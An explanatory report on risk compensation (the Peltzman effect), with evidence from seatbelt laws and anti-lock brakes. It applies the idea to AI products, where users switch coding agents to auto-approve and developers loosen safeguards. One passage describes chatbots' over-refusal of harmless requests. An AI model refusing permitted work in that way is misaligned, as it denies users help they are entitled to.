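# Do Users and Deployers Trade Away AI Safety Gains? Evidence from Cars and AI Products

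## What risk compensation is and how it is measured

Risk compensation is riskier behavior that people adopt in response to a safety improvement. A driver whose car gets better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a cyclist who puts on a helmet may ride faster. If they do, the brakes and the helmet prevent less harm than an engineer would predict from the equipment alone. Economists often call this loss the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that US vehicle safety rules had not lowered the highway death rate. Most of the research concerns road traffic, but the question of how much added safety people keep also comes up in medicine, sport and now artificial intelligence.

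The idea predates Peltzman. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks wrote that more efficient brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin. About a decade later Smeed agreed that better roads tempt motorists to go faster, but saw no reason why the extra speed should always cancel the benefit exactly. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, opens with both remarks. Researchers are still divided, roughly, over whether changes in behavior fully cancel the safety benefit.

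### Part of the gain, or all of it

The weaker claim is that people give up some of the safety gain. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains the economics behind it. Peltzman assumed that drivers want safety but also want what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and less effort spent on care. More intensity means a higher chance of dying. With a safety device, each extra bit of speed adds less danger, so drivers go faster, just as people buy more of a good when its price falls. They end up running more risk than the engineer assumed, though quite possibly less than before the device arrived. Peltzman's model does not predict how much of the gain will be lost.

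The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib in 2023, gives an example in the opposite direction. On a family drive at 65 to 70 mph, his daughter wanted to unbuckle her seatbelt to reach a book in the back. He let her, but slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done. Henderson also points out that driving faster benefits the driver, if only by saving time, and that a count of deaths and injuries leaves this benefit out.

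The stronger claim is risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that people have a target level of risk, which they accept in exchange for the benefits of an activity, and regulate their behavior around it much as a thermostat regulates temperature. As the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes the theory, drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target and adjust. Together, these adjustments produce the accident rate, which in turn affects how risky driving feels, sometimes after a delay. A new device can disturb this loop for a while, but unless it changes the target, the accident rate per hour on the road drifts back to its earlier level. Wilde therefore expected little from engineering and hoped for more from programs that make people want to be safe, such as rewards for accident-free work.

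His best-known evidence is Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand driving in 1967. Vrolix recounts that deaths and injuries immediately dropped sharply, because everyone expected chaos and drove with great care, then returned to their earlier levels within about a year. This is good evidence that perceived danger changes behavior, but much weaker evidence that drivers completely offset the benefit of every safety device, since the switch brought no lasting engineering improvement for them to offset.

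Evans thought the theory plainly false. US deaths per unit of distance traveled were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and some types of road are several times as risky as others. Wilde could answer that his target is a level of risk per hour or per person, not per unit of distance, and he argued that the traffic accident rate per head had shown no downward trend once periods of high unemployment were excluded. Evans replied that no reasonable conversion from distance to time brings such differences close to zero. A deeper problem is that Wilde gave no way to measure the target independently, so a defender can explain any lasting improvement by supposing that the target moved. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor list three ways people might cancel a safety gain under the theory (acting differently in the same setting, switching to another mode of travel,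 or avoiding the risk) and report little empirical support for the scheme.

Risk homeostasis therefore does not hold as a general law. A complete offset is still possible in a particular case, and measurement is needed to determine whether it occurred.

### Evans's feedback parameter

Evans proposed a simple way to put very different cases on one scale. Start with the engineering effect, the reduction in harm that a safeguard would bring if nobody changed their behavior. (A safeguard here is any feature, setting, rule or training choice meant to reduce harm from a product.) Then observe the reduction that actually follows. Evans related the two by

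actual change = (1 + f) × engineering effect

where f, the feedback parameter, measures the behavioral response. Rearranged, f is the actual change divided by the engineering effect, minus one.

Let f be the actual reduction in harm divided by the expected reduction, minus 1. Suppose engineers expect a device to cut harm by 40%. If harm falls by 30%, f = 30/40 − 1 = −0.25, so changed behavior has removed a quarter of the expected gain, a share called the offset. If harm does not fall at all, f = −1. If harm rises by 10%, the reduction is −10%, so f = −10/40 − 1 = −1.25, and people would have been safer without the device.

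| Harm after a device with a 40% engineering effect | f | A case that Evans placed in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by more than 40% | above 0 | The 1974 US speed limit, if roads it did not cover also became safer (uncertain) |
| Falls by 40% | 0 | Protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about |
| Falls by 30% | −0.25 | Studded winter tires |
| Does not change | −1 | Compulsory vehicle inspection, for which researchers had shown no clear benefit |
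| Rises by 10% | −1.25 | Painted pedestrian crossings |

The cases belong to ranges rather than to the exact figures beside them, because Evans considered most of the evidence too uncertain for a specific number. In one of his examples, an experiment on closed roads, drivers waiting at a junction judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters switched the waiting car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety margin, which is the distance (here in time) between how someone operates a system and the point where harm becomes likely. Drivers then accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using up about three-quarters of the extra margin. Another example, at the far end of the scale, is a five-year comparison of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, in which cars hit 177 people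 on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans suspected that the paint made pedestrians feel secure while drivers took no more care than before.

The accuracy of f depends on the accuracy of the engineering estimate. If tests exaggerated the effect of the device above and its true effect was 30%, then a 30% fall in harm means that nobody changed their behavior, yet the formula still gives −0.25. Evans preferred the term "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation" because the second term assumes an explanation for the shortfall, and f measures only its size.

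### Harm per use and total harm

The value of f can also depend on how one measures harm. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, causes two harmful incidents per thousand tasks. People give it a million tasks a year, so it causes 2,000 incidents a year. A new safeguard halves the rate to one per thousand, but people then trust the agent more and give it two million tasks a year, so it still causes 2,000 incidents. In this case, f is 0 if one counts incidents per task and −1 if one counts incidents per year.

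Economists of accident law distinguish between care level and activity level. The care level is how much precaution someone takes while doing something, such as how cautiously they drive each mile. The activity level is how much of it they do, such as how many miles they drive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law article on insuring AI companies, draws this distinction. Wilde illustrated risk compensation with the example of a cigarette half as deadly as the ordinary kind. If health worries are the only thing holding smokers back, they will smoke twice as many, and the risk to each smoker will stay the same.

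The right count depends on the purpose. A person deciding whether to hand over one more task cares about the rate, while a regulator or a hospital has to deal with the total. An unchanged total does not mean that the safeguard achieved nothing, because the second million tasks were presumably worth something to the people who asked for them. But a company that reports only its incident rate has not shown whether there are fewer incidents overall.

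### When people compensate

James Hedlund, in a review he first gave as a lecture in 2000, described risk compensation as the idea that we "use up" added safety through riskier actions. People respond strongly to some safeguards and not at all to others, and Hedlund named four conditions that make risk compensation more likely, which Vrolix lists.

1. People notice the measure. Brakes and studded tires announce themselves every time the driver uses them.
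2. It affects them. The measure makes the task physically easier or harder, changes their attitude, or makes them feel safer.
3. They have a motive to change. A driver in a hurry has a use for extra grip, and one who is happy at the present speed does not.
4. They have the freedom to change. Police seldom enforce most traffic laws strictly, so drivers have a lot of room. A worker on a tightly supervised task has little.

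Hedlund's rules of thumb only identify when not to expect people to compensate for a measure, which is when it fails one of these conditions. The traffic researcher Bjoernskau makes the same point about the third condition in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, calling a motive necessary but not sufficient because the driver must also be able to act on it.

The first condition has the strongest support. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response. He added that drivers respond to changes in how the car handles and how likely a crash is, but hardly at all to changes in how badly a crash would hurt them, a pattern Hedlund's list does not quite capture. His explanation was that drivers get constant feedback about grip and braking, while death on the road is too rare and abstract to guide how they drive. He thought the prospect of a $20 fine controls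 speed more than the link between speed and death does.

### Behavior that looks like compensation

Several other things produce the same outward picture, a safety measure followed by careless behavior or disappointing results, and they call for different remedies.

Habituation to warnings is different from risk compensation. Someone who has dismissed the same pop-up fifty times stops reading it because it is familiar, not because it makes them feel safer. The Campbell Institute, a workplace-safety body, treats the two as separate theories in its review of why people take risks. Fewer and better-timed warnings may cure habituation, but they would not stop a driver from knowingly going faster because the car has better brakes.

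Overreliance on automation starts from a mistake about what a system can do. Early adaptive cruise control slowed the car for slower traffic ahead but did not respond to stopped vehicles, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* warned that drivers might not know this. A driver who looks away because they believe the car will brake for a stationary queue is overrelying on it. Risk compensation does not require such a mistake, since a driver can understand the brakes perfectly and still choose to follow more closely. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* raises the possibility that people will put off seeing a doctor because they assume that a search engine is screening their queries for signs of illness and will alert them. The paper calls this risk compensation, but if no such alert is coming, it is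 also overreliance.

That paper also uses "moral hazard" as another name for risk compensation, but the two are better kept separate. Moral hazard arises when someone else will bear the cost of a loss. For example, a driver with full insurance may park on a less safe street. The insurance hasn't made theft less likely, and the driver takes less care only because the insurer will pay and can't see where the car is parked at night.

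The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is selection, where riskier people choose the safer equipment. Evans cites a study in which drivers with a national sports-car racing license crashed more often on ordinary roads than similar drivers without one. Perhaps their skill made them bold, or perhaps bold people apply for racing licenses and would have crashed even more without the training. Cycling research has the same problem. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews this research and describes one study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they never did. That result could come entirely from riskier cyclists choosing to wear helmets. In another study it reviews, helmets made no difference to speed.

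### How people could offset an AI safeguard

In a car, the same person usually notices the better brakes, benefits from going faster and does the driving. With AI products, these roles are split. A developer builds the model or vehicle system and decides how cautious it is. A deployer, meaning a business or public body, configures the system and puts it to use. Users decide what to ask of it and how closely to watch it. Any of them can give up part of the safety gained from a safeguard, in three main ways.

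A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, an error researchers call over-refusal. Users complain, leave poor ratings or cancel, and this user pressure leads the developer to make the next version less cautious.

Configuration choices are the settings that users and deployers choose in a product. For example, a coding agent may show a permission prompt to get the user's approval before it carries out an action. The user can often switch to auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time. A deployer can likewise loosen or tighten a content filter.

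Competitive tuning is a change the developer makes in response to rivals. If a rival's chatbot answers more readily, or a rival's driverless car hesitates less at junctions, the developer may adjust its own product to be faster or more helpful, even though no customer has complained.

Hedlund's conditions apply separately to users, deployers and developers. Users may never notice a change in a model's training, but the developer knows about it. A deployer that locks its settings prevents users from loosening them but can still loosen them itself.

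In the strict sense, risk compensation occurs only when added safety leads people to take more risk. A user who turns off an AI agent's permission prompts because the agent now works in a sealed-off environment, where it can do little damage, is compensating, like a driver who goes faster because the car has better brakes. A user who turns them off because they are tiresome is more like a driver who doesn't wear the seatbelt. This also reduces the safety gain, but it isn't a response to added safety.

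A laboratory result cannot show how much safety a product delivers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past engineering disasters to AI, argues that safety can only be judged in the context of use, and gives seatbelts as an example of a feature that can lead to riskier operation. A model's score on a refusal test is at best an estimate of the engineering effect, which is the safety gain expected if people don't change their behavior.

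### Did the safeguard cause the bolder use?

AI models also become more capable from one version to the next, and people would give a more capable model bigger and riskier jobs even if its safeguards stayed the same. In every AI case, we therefore have to ask whether the safeguard caused the bolder use or whether rising capability would have caused it anyway.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) offers a convincing test of risk compensation. In more than 4,500 encounters, testers asked passers-by in Paris for directions, sometimes wearing a mask and sometimes not. The researchers decided who met a masked tester, which removes the problem of selection. Pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimeters closer when the tester wore a mask. In a virtual-reality version with 64 participants, people approached a masked character 12% to 18% closer,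 and those who thought the mask lowered their risk the most came closest. The effect disappeared when the mask didn't change someone's sense of risk. So the mask caused people to come closer by making them feel safer, as Wilde's account of the driver would suggest. This offset only part of the mask's protection. Even under the deliberately harsh assumptions that a mask blocks just half the risk and people stand 15 centimeters closer, the mask still reduced risk overall.

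AI products seldom allow such a clean comparison, because developers tend to release new safeguards together with more capable models. In the earlier example, the agent's tasks rose from one million to two million after the safeguard arrived, and a simple before-and-after comparison gave f = −1 for total harm. But suppose people would have given the more capable agent 1.8 million tasks even without the safeguard. At the old rate of two incidents per thousand tasks, that would have meant 3,600 incidents. The actual number was 2,000, a reduction of 44% against an engineering effect of 50%, so f is about −0.11. With the same incident counts, the safeguard can appear to have achieved nothing or to have kept nearly all of its engineering effect, depending on how many tasks we assume people would have given the agent without it.

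Risk compensation also depends on whether fear of harm was holding anyone back in the first place. *notes on risk compensation*, an essay built around an economic model of an AI lab's choices, suggests a possible case in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its behavior. This training makes models more reliable and so may make labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. A reader objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". If labs are already going as fast as they can, a safeguard can't lead them to speed up. The essay's author largely agreed about the labs of the time, but expected restraint, and with it compensation, to grow if AI came to offer very large benefits alongside very large risks. Likewise, a user who approved every command unread before the sealed-off environment arrived had little caution left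 to give up, so switching to auto-approve afterwards may hardly change the harm.

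## Seatbelt laws

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seatbelts for all occupants as part of a package that, according to Henderson on Econlib, also included energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. States only began fining people for not wearing seatbelts in the 1980s. These later laws are a much cleaner test of risk compensation, but the dispute over it began with the earlier rules.

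### Peltzman's 1975 study

Engineering studies implied that 20% more people would die on the highways each year without the required safety devices. Sam Peltzman tested this forecast in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He used a statistical model based on economic, demographic and other factors to estimate what the death rate would have been without regulation, then compared that estimate with the actual rate. In a 2016 interview in Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that the research assistant who did the estimating couldn't find any benefit.

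The mix of deaths had changed, though. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars, while more pedestrians died and more nonfatal accidents happened. Peltzman thought this was how sensible drivers would respond to better protection. They take more risks, and some of the extra crashes hit people outside cars. His most confident claim was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). A weakness in his original analysis was that the shift from occupant to pedestrian deaths appeared when he followed deaths over time, but not when he compared places with one another.

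Peltzman's "virtually complete" offset also covers more than risk compensation. He gave two reasons why the engineers' forecast was too high. Drivers responded to the safety devices by taking more risks, and some buyers would have wanted safer cars even without the rules, so the forecast credited regulation with lives that the market would have saved anyway. Only the drivers' response is a Peltzman effect as this report uses the term. In a longer study from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he argued that the rules had reduced the loss from an accident more than market forces alone would have, and that this had led drivers to take more risks.

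A textbook version of his theory shows how a full offset could arise. In LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a driver chooses an accident risk x between 0 and 1, and gets driving intensity equal to S × x, where S measures how safe the car is. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and the model sets satisfaction at (1 − x) × S × x. This is highest at x = 0.5 whatever the value of S, because S only multiplies the whole expression. If S doubles, an engineer who assumes unchanged driving expects the risk to fall from 50% to 25%. The driver instead doubles the intensity and keeps the risk at 50%, so f, Evans's measure of the behavioral response, is −1. (The risks are unrealistically high to make the graph readable.) But this result depends on the formula chosen for the driver's tastes, and with other tastes the risk would fall.

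### The critics and Peltzman's reply

Joksch and Peltzman (1976), in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, set out H. C. Joksch's criticism of Peltzman's statistics and Peltzman's reply in one issue of a journal. Joksch thought that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with each other, and that important factors were missing. When he rebuilt the equations that tracked deaths over time, he found them unstable, and so useless for prediction. This is a serious problem because the study depends on predicting how many people would have died without safety regulation. The comparisons across places gave different results for important factors than the comparisons over time, and Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers didn't match how often they had accidents.

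*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) argues that Peltzman's death rates combined groups that should have been treated separately, and that some of his proxies distorted the results. For example, if more people take up motorcycling, more people outside cars will die, even if car drivers are as careful as before. When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the distorting proxies, the same model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrians.

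Other economists later revisited the question and mostly found a smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also followed deaths over time and found some offsetting, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

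Peltzman later agreed with his critics that the evidence was poor. He told Chicago Booth Review that the study was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still held to the idea, and said his critics accepted the basic theory and disputed only the size of the response in particular cases. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson thought the evidence gave the theory no support.

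All of this work was limited because the whole country had adopted the rules at the same time. Other changes in those years, such as in incomes or the number of motorcycles, could also raise or lower deaths, and researchers had to guess how to correct for them. Belts also work only when worn, and rules about what carmakers install can't make people wear them.

### Laws that make people buckle up

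New York became the first state to require belt use, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next decade or so. A primary law lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while a secondary law lets them fine the driver only after stopping the car for another offense. Because states acted in different years, researchers can compare those that had just passed a law with those that had not.

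Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used this variation across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Their data on belt use came mostly from observers posted at intersections. In the average state, 31% of people in front seats wore belts before the law and 48% immediately after.

Comparing deaths in places with different rates of belt use can be misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. In the simplest comparison, places with more belt use had more deaths, both inside and outside cars, which looks like a huge Peltzman effect. Garbacz, who had found little sign of compensation in 1985, published several papers in the early 1990s in which belt use seemed useless or even harmful. Cohen and Einav thought this was probably because danger had led to more belt use, rather than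 the reverse.

Cohen and Einav estimated the effect of seatbelts on deaths using only the changes in belt use that resulted from the laws. A secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22. The timing of the laws depended on legislative calendars and arguments about individual rights, and Cohen and Einav found no sign that rising deaths had prompted them. So if deaths fall when a law raises belt use, the belts are the likely cause. By this estimate, each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year.

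Cohen and Einav tested whether seatbelts lead to careless driving by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A car's seatbelts can't protect these people, so belt use could affect their deaths only by changing how people drive. About 5,000 of them died each year, compared with 35,000 car occupants. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant effect of belt use on these deaths. They also found none in a smaller check of accident counts, which covered 17 states over six years.

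In the main estimate, deaths outside the car rose slightly with belt use, by enough to cancel about 13% of the lives saved inside it. The margin of error runs from a small extra benefit to an offset of roughly 40%. In a second version, which works in percentage changes, deaths outside the car fell as belt use rose. A full offset looks very unlikely on these estimates, but they don't rule out a modest one.

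Cohen and Einav also related deaths directly to the laws, leaving out belt use. When they worked in percentages, primary laws were associated with a rise of about 8% in deaths among people outside the car. The rise disappeared when they didn't use percentages. They suspected that something other than belts was responsible, because belt use itself showed no such effect, but they didn't know what.

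Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the federal government's estimate of 5,536. If the federal figure is the engineering effect, f is between −0.73 and −0.46, which means careless driving has offset 46% to 73% of the gain. Cohen and Einav instead attributed the gap to the federal figure's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from the use that roadside observers record. If drivers had become so much more reckless, one would also expect a visible rise in pedestrian deaths.

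### The evidence to 2019

Between 1998 and 2019, another 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary laws. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's results, then added data from those years. It also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can give biased estimates when a law's effect differs between states or grows over time.

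Primary laws cut deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%, depending on the period and method. The estimated effect of secondary laws was smaller, and was no longer distinguishable from zero under the newer method. Deaths among people outside the car showed no clear change in the main results.

The reduction in occupant deaths grew from about 5% in the year a primary law took effect to more than 8% four or more years later. Under risk homeostasis, Wilde's theory that people return to a target level of risk, the reduction should have faded as drivers got used to their belts.

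The results are more mixed in the versions that give populous states more weight. The table shows results from the newer method with data to 2019. The percentages are rough because they come from rounded estimates. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change in the law | Deaths in cars, all states equal | Deaths outside cars, all states equal | Deaths in cars, weighted by population | Deaths outside cars, weighted by population |
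|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law to secondary | −1% | +6% | −2% | +8% |
| No law to primary | −7%* | −7% | −9%* | −6% |
| Secondary to primary | +2% | +21% | −2% | +9%* |

The last row is the best evidence for compensation in this literature. Upgrading to a primary law gets more people to wear belts, yet deaths in cars barely changed and, with population weights, deaths outside cars rose. Anderson and colleagues note that this rise is significant in three of their four weighted versions and fits risk compensation. However, two of those three are the same estimate for 1983 to 1997, with the margin of error calculated differently. That estimate covers only six upgrades, and California's must dominate it when weighted by population. When extended to 2019, the ordinary method finds almost no rise. The newer method still finds one, and that result is hard to dismiss because weighting by population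 is reasonable when the question is how many people die.

Belt use probably does not explain the rise. If wearing a belt makes drivers careless, pedestrian deaths should rise most under the laws that increase belt use most. Moving from no law to a primary law raised belt use by 22 points, against about 13 for upgrading a secondary law to a primary one. Yet in the weighted estimates, deaths outside the car rose after upgrades, while after new primary laws they fell slightly if they changed at all. Cohen and Einav's percentage version fits this argument less well. It shows similar rises of 8% to 9% after both kinds of change, though only the rise under new primary laws is statistically significant, and with data to 2019 neither is. Because the result depends on the method and the years covered, it could as easily reflect noise, or some other difference between the states, as a change in how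 people drive.

### Evans's estimate

Before most of these data existed, Leonard Evans estimated in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that f for belt laws was between −0.1 and 0.2, meaning that drivers give up at most a tenth of the gain and may add as much as a fifth to it. He thought f was almost certainly not exactly zero, because belt laws were so visible and widely discussed, but he was certain it was nowhere near −1.

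He had three reasons. First, deaths fell after belt laws by about as much as he expected, once he allowed for how many people started wearing belts, how well belts work in a crash, and who the new wearers were. The least careful drivers tend to be the last to buckle up, so the people a law persuades are safer drivers than the holdouts and have less to gain from a belt. Second, field studies found that drivers whom the law had compelled to wear belts drove much like non-wearers. Third, when drivers on a test track switched between wearing a belt and not wearing one, their speed didn't change in any systematic way.

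Evans thought f was slightly positive, if anything, perhaps because fastening a seatbelt reminds people that they might crash. A small response would also fit his broader view that drivers react mainly to how a car handles, since seatbelts, unlike better brakes, don't affect handling.

### What crash records can identify

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that much of the research on car safety can't support conclusions of this kind. They object that crash records include only people who crashed. Suppose a group of unbelted drivers has 100 crashes and 10 deaths. Belts halve the chance of dying in a crash, but if they also make drivers bolder, the same group might have 120 crashes and 6 deaths when belted. The crash records would show deaths per crash falling by 50%, from 10% to 5%. Total deaths would have fallen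 by only 40%, so f would be −0.2, but the records wouldn't reveal it. Estimating the true effect from crash records alone requires assuming that belts don't change how often people crash, which is the point in dispute.

Controlled trials have a different problem. A crash test has no driver making choices, and a driver on a closed course faces little of the danger and few of the reasons to hurry that affect driving on a real road. Maheshri and Winston prefer data that cover everyone in a state, including the many drivers who never crash, as long as something like a staggered law provides a fair comparison.

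This objection applies directly to Evans, whose test-track evidence is a controlled trial and whose figure for how well belts work came from crash records, by comparing belted and unbelted people in the same car. Maheshri and Winston add that people who travel with someone of the opposite belt habit are an unusual group. The complaint about crash records doesn't apply to the field studies, which observed real traffic, but they compared people compelled to wear belts with an estimate of how non-wearers drive. Evans's range for f therefore looks too narrow. His rejection of −1 still holds because the state data support it independently.

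Maheshri and Winston's complaint about crash records does not apply to Cohen and Einav or to Anderson and colleagues, and Maheshri and Winston name both studies as examples of the approach they favor. The complaint also does not apply to Peltzman's study, which used overall death rates, or to Crandall and Graham's evidence on deaths over time. But neither of these two studies covered rules that states adopted at different times, so Joksch's worry about unstable predictions still applies to Peltzman. The complaint applies to only part of Robertson's evidence. His reworking of Peltzman's model used overall deaths, but the studies he cited in support looked at occupants in crashes, which is the kind of study Maheshri and Winston reject.

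Maheshri and Winston go further and treat the gap between the methods as a measure of the bias. Crash tests and crash records suggest that seatbelts reduce deaths by roughly 40% to 60%, while the state studies find about 10% or less. Most of this gap arises because the studies measure different things, which Maheshri and Winston acknowledge but say can't explain the contrast. The 40% to 60% is the benefit to a person who puts on a belt, while the 5% to 9% is the effect of a law that persuades about a fifth of people to do so. If belts cut the risk of death by 42%, as Evans estimated, and a primary law raises belt use from 31% to 53%, deaths in cars should fall by about 11% with no change in driving.

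Compared with that 11%, an actual fall of 5% to 9% puts f between about −0.5 and −0.2. This range probably overstates the compensation, because it assumes that people who start wearing seatbelts because of a law are average drivers, when the riskiest drivers are those who still don't wear them.

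## Anti-lock brakes

Drivers gave up little, if any, of the protection from seatbelts, which do nothing until a crash happens. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) help drivers avoid the crash, which can let them go faster or follow more closely.

In an emergency, most drivers brake too hard and lock the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) sense when a wheel is about to lock, release its brake for an instant and reapply it, many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes track tests by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. With ABS on, the vehicles stayed straight in all 494 straight-line panic stops. With it off, they swung round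 in 72 of 88 stops on wet road sealant, a very slippery surface. ABS typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet pavement, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel, because locked wheels push up a bank of stones that helps stop the car.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A driver whose brakes need 14% less road can therefore go about 8% faster, say 54 mph instead of 50, and still brake within the same distance, or stay at 50 and follow the car ahead more closely. A seatbelt can reduce injury in a crash but doesn't shorten braking distance, so a belted driver who speeds up is more likely to crash.

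In 1986 Langwieder estimated the engineering effect from the records of German cars without ABS. He forecast that fitting ABS to every car in Germany would prevent 10% to 15% of crashes involving injury or heavy damage (cited in Broughton and Baughan, 2000, *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*).

### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. They were testing a prediction of Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, that ABS would bring no lasting benefit because it does not change how much risk drivers accept. Random assignment matters because German insurers found that cars with ABS crashed more often than similar cars without it, which could mean that riskier drivers had bought ABS.

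In the crash records for 1981 to 1983, drivers with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net difference. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also studied how the drivers accelerated, behaved and thought about risk, and identified six ways in which they compensated. Some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how much ABS would help in certain conditions. According to *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, the drivers seemed to reduce their caution on snow and ice by more than the better brakes justified.

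Counting crashes gives f = −1, a full offset. But the extra crashes were milder than those ABS prevented, so Evans placed ABS between −1 and 0. A finding of "no net difference" is also weak unless it is based on many crashes. Clearly distinguishing a 10% fall from chance takes roughly 700 crashes in each group, so a taxi trial could easily miss a benefit of the size Langwieder forecast.

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (Sagberg and colleagues, 1997) compared ABS with airbags, which, like seatbelts, only help once a crash has happened. The researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and had the drivers fill in a questionnaire on arrival. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead significantly more closely than those without. They were no faster, but heavy traffic may have kept all the drivers below their preferred speed. Drivers with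 ABS also changed lanes less and wore seatbelts less often, but the drivers' backgrounds or other features of their cars could explain both differences. The researchers concluded that people compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment that prevents injuries.

This agrees with Evans's view that drivers react to how a car handles. But the Oslo taxis were not randomly assigned, and we can't tell from a shorter gap how many extra crashes it causes, so we can't calculate f from this study.

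### The US crash record

The best evidence on the effects of ABS in ordinary traffic comes from Kahane and Dang, who used US crash data from 1995 to 2007. They compared cars of the same make and model with and without ABS. For each group, they divided the number of crashes ABS might affect by the number it should hardly affect, such as crashes in which the car was hit while standing still. The second number approximates how much the cars were on the road.

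The table gives their estimates for cars. A minus sign means fewer crashes with ABS.

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet, snowy or icy roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, wet, snowy or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Sliding sideways into a fixed object (part of the row above) | +30% | +85% | +20% | +43% |
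| At-fault collisions with other vehicles | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |
| Hitting pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |

ABS had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, because cars hit fewer pedestrians and other vehicles but ran off the road more often. Fatal run-off-road crashes rose by a statistically significant 9%, compared with 28% in the early 1990s. ABS reduced the total number of crashes by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans), and it prevented about the same share of crashes with nonfatal injuries.

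Langwieder forecast a reduction of 10% to 15%, so a 6% reduction puts f between −0.6 and −0.4. For fatal crashes, f would be close to −1 if ABS should have reduced them by nearly as much. Both estimates of f are rough because the forecast was for Germany and covered a different range of crashes.

The net benefit may be slightly smaller than it looks. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) studied seven General Motors models that gained ABS between one model year and the next. On wet roads, the cars with ABS were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This can happen even if nobody drives more boldly, because a car that stops sooner leaves less room for the one following it. Kahane and Dang counted cars hit from behind among the fatal crashes that ABS should not affect. If ABS makes such crashes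 more common, their method overstates its benefit.

A smaller drop in crashes than expected does not show that drivers took more risks. Checking that requires observing how people drive. Researchers at Purdue University nevertheless concluded from five years of accidents in Washington State that ABS and airbags made drivers more aggressive and less vigilant, according to Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again*.

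### Looking for bolder driving

NHTSA has twice compared how people drive with and without ABS. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speeds of 7,464 cars and light trucks from overpasses at four sites on Ohio highways, then used their license plates to find out which had ABS. Vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 mph, and those without it averaged 69.5 mph.

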